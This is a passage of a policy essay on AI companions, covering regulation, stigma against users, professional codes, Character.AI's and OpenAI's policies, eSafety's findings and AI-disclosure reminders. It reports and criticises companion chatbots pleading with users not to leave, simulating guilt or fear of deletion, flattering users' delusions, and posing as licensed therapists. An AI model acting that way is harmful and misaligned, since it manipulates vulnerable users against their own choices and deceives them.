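The restrictions on simulated relationships have a similar problem. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that the ban on posing as a human extends to fictional humans. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to play her sister so she can rehearse a difficult conversation. She knows it is an exercise, but the chatbot would be speaking as a human with a personal relationship to her. If she has not passed an age check, a cautious company might refuse her request rather than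 risk a fine.

Flattery can still do harm. One survey respondent in *Large Language Lovers* preferred GPT-5 because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". But an adult who wants less flattery may not want the state to define it.

### An adult in a delusional or suicidal state

Suppose a man comes to believe that his AI companion is an imprisoned woman who sends him coded messages. He wants the companion to agree and resents any suggestion that he is ill. The autonomy argument applies to choices people make with a roughly accurate idea of what they are choosing, and he no longer has one. A companion that keeps agreeing with him makes his mistake harder to correct.

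A false or unusual belief can't by itself justify intervention. One interviewee left a religion partly under a companion's influence, and few people would want a provider to prevent that. The provider would have to scan private conversations for signs of danger or a loss of contact with reality, and it would sometimes be wrong because it would see only what the user types.

The choice between remedies is clearer for suicidal users. A crisis referral gives the user a phone number and leaves them free to continue. FIRE objects to a New York bill, S 5668, that would instead shut down certain companions for 24 hours after a user expressed possible thoughts of self-harm. A lockout could take away the user's only company when they most need it, and teach them to hide such thoughts in future. The case for autonomy is convincing against the lockout but not against the referral, which places little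 burden on users and may reach someone whose wish to die will pass.

### A product that makes leaving difficult

According to Brinsa, the sponsor of S9051B described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, using guilt to prolong the relationship. Adults have encountered similar behaviour. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* had a companion that showed reluctance to end conversations, and three described companions that expressed fear of disappearing. These displays of vulnerability often strengthened the bond. They don't prove that a company planned the effect, since they can also arise from a model's training or from the user's own role-play.

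Whatever its origin, this behaviour is hard to defend on grounds of autonomy. A woman who says goodnight has chosen to leave, and a companion that pleads with her to stay is working against that choice. Anyone who thinks adults should decide for themselves has reason to support a rule that the companion must let her go, such as China's requirement that a service stop promptly when the user asks to leave. The companion could still be as affectionate as she likes until then. Some adults may enjoy the pleading, and a provider could offer it as a setting that is off by default, though a user who has become dependent might struggle to turn it off again.

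### Restraining the company instead

Supporters of regulation reply that a rule for companies does not restrain users. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI targets the company over matters including its human-like design, and seeks nothing from its users (Bloomberg Government, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 2026). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also directed their claims at the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of those claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. Even EFF, a leading critic of the GUARD Act, accepts some restraints on providers, since it recommends enforcement against bad actors and stronger privacy law for everyone.

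The reply works well for conduct that users never asked for. Customers are not exercising their freedom when a company sells their intimate conversations, hides the way to cancel, or changes a companion's personality without notice. Rules against these practices would give users more control, which many participants in *Large Language Lovers* wanted.

The argument that rules restrain only the provider is weaker when they govern what the companion says, because the companion's words are half of the user's conversation. If a law forbade a chatbot to tell a 40-year-old that it loves him, the company would pay any fine, but the law would also restrict what he can hear. To justify restricting adults' conversations in this way, a legislature would need much better evidence of harm than the studies of Replika provide.

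## Does stigma reduce harm or hide it?

A stranger can call someone delusional for loving a chatbot without having to show a court, or anyone else, that stigma reduces harm. Such ridicule may deter some people from starting a relationship with an AI companion. It may also isolate those who continue, so that nobody close to them notices if the relationship becomes harmful. Interviews with users provide a good deal of evidence about the isolation but very little about the deterrence.

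### What users hide, and from whom

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* is a University of Washington study based on interviews with 16 people whose AI romances began when they were 18 to 25. Twelve of them also spent a week reviewing their chat histories and sharing screenshots of important moments. Many felt ashamed as the relationship deepened. One man had artist friends who strongly opposed AI, so he told them he didn't use it, and he hated "living a lie". He gave up his companion out of shame, became lonely and went back to it.

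He stopped out of shame, but he still had nobody else to talk to. Seven of the 16 broke up with a companion, and five of those seven returned. A woman who stayed away said she had been spending more time with her friends and no longer needed the distraction.

*The AI Amplifier Effect* draws on more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language online community devoted to AI romance. It describes their position as "accept, yet not accepted". AI romance was increasingly visible online, but participants hid their own relationships from friends and family to avoid being called delusional. Several were relieved that they didn't have to defend themselves to the interviewers, and told them things they would have kept from a sceptic. People in their position might also tell a sceptical doctor less.

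An earlier study, *'My Dataset of Love'*, found no evidence of stigma. Its interviewees enthusiastically shared their AI romances on social media. One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* calls her AI partner her "dataset of love", so the two studies may share some participants. People could well talk openly about these relationships with sympathetic strangers online but not mention them at home.

Shame also affects people who use general assistants. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users who had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They also interviewed 15 users of each. About a third of the interviewees reported negative consequences such as shame and dependence, so the share who felt ashamed may be smaller. One man said his family and friends would think he was crazy if they knew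 about his Replika.

Some users have good reason to be careful about telling others they have an AI companion. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users recruited from Reddit in November 2025. One had posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and deleted it within two hours because of harassment. This participant had received death and rape threats, and knew a woman whose harassers found her address and sent her letters. When another participant, a therapist, told a support group about having a companion, the group called the therapist "double-crazy".

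Participants in *Large Language Lovers* varied in how much they told their families, friends and coworkers. When one participant's husband asked for the AI relationship to stop, the participant replied that the companion was very important. Because the husband knew about the relationship, the couple could at least discuss it.

Secrecy within a couple may have little to do with stigma. Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that most young Americans who had a partner and regularly used an AI romantic companion had not fully told their partner about it. Some of them may have feared being accused of cheating, even if they felt no shame about using AI. In a poll described in Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI*, 24% of Americans thought that flirting with an AI counted as cheating, and younger people were more likely to think so.

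### Whether secrecy keeps people from help

Many people turn to AI because they are already hiding something else. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found in its survey that 39% of Americans who used chatbots for social or emotional purposes had told AI things they would not tell other people. One respondent put on "a fake smile" so friends and family wouldn't worry, but told the chatbot about being depressed. Another used AI to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action".

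*Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) found a similar pattern among users of an AI mental health tool. Shame about ordinary psychotherapy and difficulty getting access to it were most strongly associated with how helpful users found the tool, and there was little sign that cost mattered. Stigma against AI companions gives people like these something else to hide, besides the problem that led them to a chatbot. A woman too ashamed to tell a therapist she is depressed is unlikely to find it easier to say she has been confiding in Replika.

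Eom and colleagues argue that stigma reinforces dependence because users who can't talk openly about a companion lose the outside opinions that might help them judge it, and rely more on the companion and on fellow users. Some of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees also described stigma, which the researchers thought could limit how much users reached out to others. Their analysis of Reddit posts did not test whether stigma contributed to the loneliness Replika users expressed.

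This account is plausible, but interviews at a single point in time can't establish it. People who depend heavily on a companion may hide it more because they have more to hide. Even so, a user with nobody else to ask about their AI use may ask the AI, which may be a poor adviser. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 20% had used AI to assess whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much.

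A case in *The AI Amplifier Effect* suggests that openness about an AI companion can help others link it to a decline in the user's wellbeing. A woman's therapist had suggested that she talk to AI to relieve her emotions. Her partner, friends and therapist later noticed that she was doing worse, and the therapist advised her not to rely on it so much. She said she had become more selfish and quicker to take offence. People who didn't know about the companion might have noticed the same change but been unable to connect it to her use of AI.

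### The people whom interviews miss

Studies of current users leave out people deterred by disapproval, and Eom and colleagues acknowledge that their sample also excludes people who stopped after recognising harm. The most ashamed users may be missing too. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), based on interviews and diaries from 16 young adults, warns that stigma may have affected both who took part and what they disclosed. Interviews could therefore underestimate both how many people stigma deters and how much it isolates users.

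Low use of AI companions doesn't prove that stigma is working, because people have other reasons to avoid them. *Why Most Resist AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2025) attributes much of the resistance to doubt that a relationship with an AI can be real. Someone who thinks a chatbot can't care about anyone doesn't need other people's disapproval to be put off. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to ask people who had considered a companion why they decided against it, or test whether exposure to ridicule changes how many people sign up.

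There seem to be few experiments on how people judge companion users, but there are some on similar prejudices. *Exploring Prejudice Toward Tinder* found that participants formed a worse impression of an established couple if they learned that the two had met on Tinder or Facebook. Online dating is very common, so stigma can evidently last long after a practice has spread. But in an experiment with 1,006 people, described in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, participants who did not use AI were more likely to see job candidates who used it as lazy, while frequent users judged such candidates less harshly. If the same is true of companions, stigma will weaken as more people use them.

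Polls don't yet show a clear trend. In October 2025, 81% of American adults said they definitely could not have a romantic relationship with a chatbot (YouGov, *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship*, 2025). In spring 2026, 78% said so (YouGov, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*), a difference within the margin of error. The question is also an imperfect measure of stigma, since people can rule out such a relationship for themselves without disapproving of anyone else's.

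Concern about the technology has grown faster. The share of Americans very concerned that AI could worsen mental health problems rose from 35% in June 2025 to 43% the following spring. Among adults under 30, it rose from 29% to 45%. Yet young people are also the most hopeful about AI romance. Watchmen Daily Journal's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of the young adults thought AI romantic companionship would improve human happiness over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over.

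### A break-even calculation

Suppose that 1,000 people use AI companions and 5% of them, or 50 people, come to serious harm. Then 200 people stay away because of stigma, but the other 800 become isolated by it and their rate of harm rises to 7%, or 56 people. Stigma has prevented 10 cases of serious harm but caused 16 others. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

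The total stays at 50 if the rate among the remaining 800 users is 6.25%. More generally, if the original rate is r and stigma deters a share d of users, the break-even rate is r / (1 − d). Deterring a fifth of users lowers the total only if the risk to the rest rises by less than a quarter. If stigma deterred half of all users, the risk to the others could almost double and the total would still fall. If it deterred only 5%, a rise in risk of just over 5% would cancel the benefit.

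| Case | Users | Rate of serious harm | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Stigma deters 200 people and isolates the rest | 800 | 7% | 56 |
| Break-even | 800 | 6.25% | 50 |
| Stigma deters 200 low-risk people and isolates nobody | 800 | 6% | 48 |

In the last row, the rate of harm rises even though stigma has not raised anyone's risk. Suppose the 200 people who stay away are casual users with a 1% risk, so two of them would have come to harm. The other 48 cases are all among the remaining 800, whose rate is therefore 6%. A researcher who looked only at current users would see the rate go up from 5% to 6% and might conclude that stigma had increased their risk.

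Casual users are probably the easiest to deter, since they have the least to give up. A person with no other company may put up with a great deal of ridicule. If so, counting the people stigma deters would overstate how much harm it prevents.

The calculation also assumes that people who stay away come to no harm, though some would have found comfort in a companion. If two of the 200 were seriously harmed by loneliness that a companion would have relieved, the break-even rate for the other 800 would fall from 6.25% to 6%.

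### What happened with smoking

The best-studied attempt to make a common habit unacceptable is the campaign against smoking. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% by the early 2020s. Governments also raised cigarette taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors, so changing norms don't account for the whole decline. Alamar and Glantz (2006) tried to separate these influences in *Effect of Increased Social Unacceptability of Cigarettes on Reduction in Cigarette Consumption*, and estimated that a 10% increase in an index of social unacceptability went with a 3.7% fall in cigarette consumption. The index drew largely on people's views about where smoking should be allowed, so it measured disapproval of smoking more than contempt for smokers.

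Stigma also led some smokers to hide the habit. In *Who Conceals Their Smoking Status from Their Health Care Provider?* (2009), Stuber and Galea found that smokers in New York who perceived more stigma were more likely to hide their smoking from their doctors, although most smokers told them. *The Downside of Tobacco Control?* (2015), by Evans-Polce and colleagues, reviewed research on smokers who had absorbed the stigma. Some became more determined to quit, while others relapsed, resisted quitting or withdrew from other people.

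Despite these drawbacks, the anti-smoking campaign almost certainly reduced harm overall. The proportion of people who smoke fell from 42% to 11%, so the risk to each remaining smoker would have had to almost quadruple to cancel the benefit. Secrecy could not plausibly have raised the risk that much, because a cigarette is about as toxic when smoked in secret as in company.

An AI companion may do more harm to someone who uses it in secret, because isolation is part of the danger. Friends who know about it can notice if the user stops going out or starts to believe strange things. Companions also differ from cigarettes, which damage the health of most people who smoke for decades, so that deterring almost any smoker prevents some harm. Many companion users may never come to serious harm. And smokers who wanted to quit could get nicotine patches and counselling that researchers had tested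 in large trials, while no treatment for people who can't give up a companion has comparable evidence.

Smoking was also easier for other people to notice and object to. Smoke smells and harms bystanders, so non-smokers had a reason to complain that had nothing to do with the smoker's character. A man talking to Replika in bed doesn't bother people in the next room, so anyone who objects is more likely to be judging his character.

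### Blaming the user or the company

The American "truth" campaign, one of the most successful anti-smoking campaigns, directed teenagers' anger at the tobacco industry. Its advertisements, which ran nationally from 2000, showed how cigarette companies had misled the public, so a teenager could support the campaign without despising a friend who smoked. Farrelly and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*, estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school students between 1999 and 2002.

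Much of the public disapproval of AI companionship is directed at users rather than companies. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments, describes commenters calling companion users delusional or creepy. It treats these labels as attempts to exclude some people from legitimate love. A company can't learn from such comments what its product did wrong.

Stigma can even protect a company, because complaints from a user who seems unstable are less likely to be believed. One of Eom and colleagues' participants said that when users posted in a company's forums about disturbing behaviour by its companion app, the lead developer suggested they must have prompted it themselves. Another said a Replika moderator had suggested that the user had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. These explanations are easier to accept if the public already assumes that people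 with AI companions are unwell.

Disapproval of the provider gives users a reason to complain and leaves them free to ask for help. Such disapproval already has some public support. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, though the question covered AI in general.

Criticism of a company can still hurt its customers. A campaign against apps that "prey on the lonely" also implies that their users are lonely. One participant in Eom and colleagues' study was uncomfortable when people assumed that companion users had a pathology and needed rescuing. A campaign could reduce this risk by criticising a specific practice, such as making companions beg users not to leave, instead of the wish for company.

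### What user communities teach

Fellow users can relieve a person's shame without telling them to give up the companion. *The AI Amplifier Effect* describes a woman who made songs and mock advertisements with her AI partner and posted them on two Chinese social networks, where old friends responded warmly. Their encouragement gave her the confidence to comment in a larger community of people with AI partners, where she made friends. Before that, her life with the companion had involved only the two of them.

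Communities also develop norms about how to use a companion. An older member of the same community contacted users who seemed too absorbed in their relationships and shared what she had learned about managing her own emotions. She was married and had an AI partner herself, so her advice didn't imply that they were crazy. A warning from someone like her may be more persuasive than one from a relative who has never used a companion. But this is her own account, and the study didn't follow the people she advised to see whether they changed.

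The same solidarity can entrench use. A forum of people who value their AI companions may be a comforting place to ask whether six hours a day is too much, but most people who decided it was have probably left. Newcomers therefore get a misleading picture of what usually happens, and may base their expectations on it.

Social media can introduce people to AI companions before it shames them for using them. One of the young women in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* discovered Character.AI through a TikTok video of a girl showing her chat with a bot. She was already attached by the time she saw the mocking videos that made her doubt herself.

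Providers have some control over these norms too, because they run some of the forums. Two of Eom and colleagues' participants described developers who deleted negative posts, blocked critics or became confrontational with people who raised legitimate problems. In such a forum, a user whose companion starts making unwanted sexual remarks may find no similar complaints and conclude that they are at fault. An independent forum where current users could hear from people who had left would make that mistake less likely.

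## Do professional codes and company policies change what is built?

The people who build AI companions answer mainly to their employers, so the rules that affect their work most are usually the company's own. A developer who deletes users' complaints from a company forum has no licence to lose, whereas a psychologist who courted a lonely patient could lose the right to practise.

### Codes with and without a licence

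In the United States, state boards license psychologists and doctors and can suspend them or end their careers. Many boards treat a serious breach of a professional association's code of ethics as grounds for discipline, so a psychologist has a strong reason to follow the code even if an employer would prefer otherwise.

Software engineers have professional codes too, but few are licensed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, tells its members to avoid harm. It can expel a member who ignores this but can't do anything more severe, and people don't need to be members to work for an AI companion company. The body that sets American engineering licensing exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings.

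A licence can also give a professional the power to stop a project. A licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for an American bridge, so a refusal can delay construction. But if an engineer at a companion company refuses to make a character plead with users not to leave, a manager can give the task to someone else.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the ACM code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work, and told some participants to consider the code. Their decisions did not differ noticeably from those of the other participants. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and a code might still influence people slowly through their training, but showing it to developers seems to have little effect.

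A companion company can hire licensed psychologists, whose professional codes apply to them wherever they work. But those codes cover only the psychologists' own conduct, so the company can ignore their advice and release the product anyway.

### What psychologists have told the companies

The American Psychological Association (APA) has had to ask others to act on companion chatbots. In December 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission. According to Harris (2025), the letter cited the case of Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager, who had talked to a Character.AI bot that claimed to be a licensed therapist. A person who falsely made that claim could face prosecution, but the APA has no authority over a company whose chatbots do so. Twenty-two months after the letter, the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI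 Bankruptcy* (2026) still described Character.AI characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

The American Psychological Association (APA) also called on developers, in its advisory on AI and adolescents, to prioritise features that protect young people from exploitation, manipulation and the erosion of real relationships, as Wellesley Centers for Women's *Talking to AI* recounts. A second advisory, in November 2025, covered general chatbots and wellness apps. It warned people not to use generic chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional, according to the University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*. But the advisory, *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), attributes much of this use to a shortage of providers and poor insurance cover, so many of the people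 it warns have no therapist to go to instead.

Psychologists have more influence over the patients they already see. In a 2026 APA survey, 13% of psychologists said they had patients who had formed an intimate or relationship-like connection with a chatbot, according to Wysa's *American Psychological Association warns against AI therapy* (2026). Wysa sells a mental health chatbot, so it has an interest in how people read such figures. A therapist can help a patient who is becoming dependent on an AI companion, but this doesn't change the product.

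### Voluntary standards and outside ratings

Neither the Partnership on AI nor BBB National Programs can compel a company to follow a standard on companions, but they check compliance with their existing standards in different ways. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Companies that signed its 2023 framework on synthetic media agreed to publish case studies of how they applied it, so outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to report. BBB National Programs, which grew out of the Better Business Bureau, runs a unit that monitors advertising and online services for children. If a company refuses to cooperate, the unit can refer it to the FTC. A standard for companions would have more force if companies that refused to cooperate could be referred in the same way.

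People who work on responsible technology share many of the public's concerns. *AI Companions*, by Polgar and Ferentinos, reports a survey of 108 people from the network of All Tech Is Human, a non-profit. About a sixth worked in the technology industry. Of the respondents, 73% worried about over-dependence, and only 20% thought companions could reduce loneliness. The organisers call the survey non-scientific, and people who join such a network are probably more critical than their colleagues elsewhere. Many respondents blamed business models, which an individual designer can seldom change. The guide based on the survey offers recommendations to companies, and Polgar and Ferentinos still invite feedback and expect to revise it.

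Common Sense Media can check products without the company's consent. Its staff open accounts as teenagers would, test the chatbot and publish a rating. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, write that Common Sense rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall, and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support, after OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI announced a teenage mode with more safeguards. Common Sense can test how that mode replies, but only OpenAI knows how many children it mistakes for adults, how many families have linked their accounts, and how often alerts fail to reach parents. A company can also ignore a bad rating, although parents and legislators may act on it.

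### How Character.AI stopped teenagers' chats

Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in three rounds. In October 2024, on the day Setzer's family sued, the company announced changes to block minors from sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. That December, within days of a lawsuit by two Texas families, it announced further limits on romance for teenagers. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also describes a link to a suicide helpline, a reminder for all users after an hour of chat, and planned parental controls. The company told eSafety that by mid-2025 teenagers had a separate version with stricter filters and fewer characters.

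In the third round of changes, announced on 29 October 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

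The company said it had acted on news reports and on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Futurism noted that the announcement mentioned none of the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research. The company had offered teenagers open-ended chat for about three years, and lawsuits or official inquiries preceded every round of restrictions, though an ethical change of heart is possible. By late October 2025, several families were suing the company, the FTC was questioning it, and eSafety had sent it a legal notice. Journalists had also just found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child.

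Existing law can't fully explain the decision, because California's SB 243, signed earlier that month, still allowed minors to chat. The GUARD Act's sponsors introduced their federal ban only the day before the announcement, too late to have prompted such a large change by itself, though the company may have expected such a bill. The lawsuits probably mattered most, since each further injury to a teenager could have led to another claim.

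Even people close to the litigation disagreed about how much credit the company deserved. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, compared the decision to the age ratings that film and video-game companies adopted for themselves. Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, called the plan to check ages "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. Meetali Jain, another lawyer for families, objected that the ban did not change the company's incentives when designing companions for adults.

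### A policy that a buyer can reverse

A company's policy may not outlast the company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company's court filings showed the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that restricting teenagers' use ruined the company. When the company ended teenagers' chats, it also voluntarily promised to launch and fund an independent AI Safety Lab, K-12 Dive reported. The bankruptcy cast doubt on that promise.

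Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that they set nine conditions for any sale, none of which appeared in the draft contract. Ending open-ended chat had not deleted teenagers' earlier conversations. Duncan (2026) notes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the company held the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors.

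The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million for the platform. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the bidder's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the sale terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, and the buyer says it is committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

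The exclusion of minors' accounts is a term of the sale, so it should be easier to enforce than a general commitment to safety. But it doesn't stop the new owner from admitting other teenagers later. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December, one day before New York's S9051B takes effect. That law will restrict what the new owner can offer a 15-year-old in New York. In a state with no such law, a teenager's protection will depend much more on whether the new owner keeps the old policy.

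### OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance

OpenAI was studying its users' emotional wellbeing before any family sued over a suicide, so the lawsuits can't explain that interest. In 2024, some outside testers of a new, more human-sounding voice told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI then worked with MIT researchers on a study that included survey responses from more than 4,000 users.

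In August 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-5 after users complained that it had lost its warmth. Later that month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's warmth had encouraged their son's suicide. On 16 September OpenAI announced parental controls and a system to predict users' ages, and said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights sets out this sequence in *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) and describes OpenAI as "vacillating".

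In late August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed emotional reliance among several problems the company was working on. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported the results. The company had written a detailed guide to unhealthy attachment, meaning the kind that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and then trained the model towards the replies it wanted. For example, if a user says they prefer talking to AI over people, the model should welcome the conversation but encourage them to stay connected to others.

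OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. This does more than a statement of principle, because teams must measure the problem before releasing a model. However, OpenAI did not commit to a minimum score for release.

The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, or roughly 1.2 million people based on the approximately 800 million weekly users it claimed that month. In automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, 97% of the new model's replies met the guide, compared with 50% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies. This result is less dramatic, but it doesn't conflict with the automated one because the comparisons differ.

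OpenAI wrote the guide, chose the conversations and published the scores. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across three areas, also including suicide and severe mental illness, so a score of 97% suggests more certainty than is justified. None of the figures measures whether users became less dependent, since a model could recommend seeing friends in every test while a user still talked to no one else each evening.

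More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating replies. This is probably the most direct way for a profession's standards to shape an AI companion, because a psychologist's idea of a good reply becomes training material, though OpenAI decides whose advice to take.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates intended to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually. Torney and Radesky report that OpenAI's rules for users under 18 now prohibit ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging dependence or implying that it has feelings. They also point out that teenagers can make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic, which may strengthen attachment regardless of what it says about itself.

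The timing suggests that OpenAI used research and professional advice to decide what to change, and that the lawsuit and the publicity around it made the change urgent. The prospect of new laws may also have mattered, since California was about to pass SB 243. The effect of publicity is clearer in Meta's case. Reuters obtained internal guidelines that apparently allowed Meta's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which most people would expect a company policy to forbid. Meta called the examples inaccurate, but removed them.

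### Four companies under legal notice

eSafety's report of 24 March 2026 allows a comparison of what companies say they believe with what they do. All four providers told the regulator that self-harm material was harmful or unlawful and that children's unrestricted access to pornography was harmful. Yet none reliably checked ages, and eSafety found crisis referrals only at Character.AI.

The table shows what the companies reported for July to September 2025. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output.

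| Provider | On finding an under-age user | Red-teaming | Safety staff | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Ban or suspension | All models in use | 37 | Age checks in Australia, no open-ended chat for minors |
| Chai | No action | Before each release and regularly afterwards | 6.5 | No free chat in Australia |
| Nomi | Ban or suspension | Some models | None | Promised further age checks |
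| Chub AI | Ban or suspension | Some models, with no changes as a result | None | Left Australia |

Character.AI had 37 safety staff, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. With 20 million monthly users, that is one for roughly every 540,000 people, and eSafety considered the number limited. Nomi had only seven employees in total, which explains why it had no safety team. It said they shared the safety work.

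Chub AI did not check its models' output for self-harm or sexual material. It relied on choosing models that it thought were less likely to produce adult content. It said it had blocked explicit companions in Australia from July 2025, but Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN", a tool that can hide a user's location and so get round the block.

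eSafety did not test any of these answers, and one of them is disputed. It found that Chai did not direct users to help, but Chai said that a separate model took over when a user intended self-harm and provided "resources and de-escalation". Companies have a reason to describe their safeguards generously, so the true position may be worse than the table suggests. On the other hand, the notices were legally enforceable, and several answers were so unflattering that a company would hardly have volunteered them.

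Most of the improvements came after the notices, but other pressures were also growing. Chai said it had ended free access in Australia by 8 March 2026, the day before Australia's enforceable codes took effect, which suggests that the codes mattered more than the questions in the notices. A subscription may deter children without a bank card, but it doesn't establish anyone's age. Character.AI announced its worldwide ban on teenagers' chats two weeks after receiving its notice, when it was also facing the American lawsuits. According to eSafety, Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026. Nomi added a hidden instruction telling each companion to reject child abuse material and not to encourage self-harm, a simple change that it could have made earlier.

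### Which companies norms reach

Character.AI and OpenAI had well-known brands and wealthy backers. Journalists tested their products, and families could find lawyers willing to sue them in American courts. Such companies have reasons to adopt a policy before a law requires it. Chub AI had no safety staff and left the country in response to the prospect of regulation. Public criticism might even bring such a company users who want fewer restrictions.

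Norms can still protect many children if they change what the largest provider does. In eSafety's survey, 5% of Australian children had ever used Character.AI, compared with 1% for Chai and less than 1% each for Chub AI and Nomi. Since 8% had used any AI companion, Character.AI's policy was relevant to more than half of those users. How much they benefited depends on whether the age checks worked and what the teenagers used instead.

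Adults have gained less from these policies. OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance apply to users of any age, but Character.AI kept open-ended chat for everyone over 18. Jain expected the next wave of lawsuits to be about harm to adults, and those cases may determine how soon companies write similar policies for adult users.

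## Do reminders that the companion is an AI protect users?

New York requires AI companion providers to remind users of every age, at least once every three hours of continued use, that they aren't talking to a human. Such a reminder could help someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person. It is less clear how it could help someone who has always known that their partner is a chatbot but can't stop talking to it.

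### What the user believes

A reminder that the companion is an AI can prevent harm only when the harm comes from believing it is human. A man who sends money to a chatbot because he thinks it is a woman in another city would probably stop if he believed the reminder. A reminder would not protect a woman who knows her companion is an AI but stays up until three talking to it because it is kinder than anyone she knows.

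Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius said in an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026) that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, connect this with the ELIZA effect, first observed in 1966, in which people attribute emotions to something they know is a program.

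New York's notice doesn't address that belief. The statute, in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, although Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, reports that the notice must also state that the companion can't feel human emotion. A North Carolina bill described by Frei and Sparzynski would make companions disclose that they are statistical models without emotions or preferences.

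The companion's own messages can also undermine the notice, and one sentence every three hours is a weak counter to a whole evening of them. One woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that kept asking whether she really loved him or was only there because he met a need. Another participant came to see a companion as "more like a person" than a tool.

### The argument against reminders

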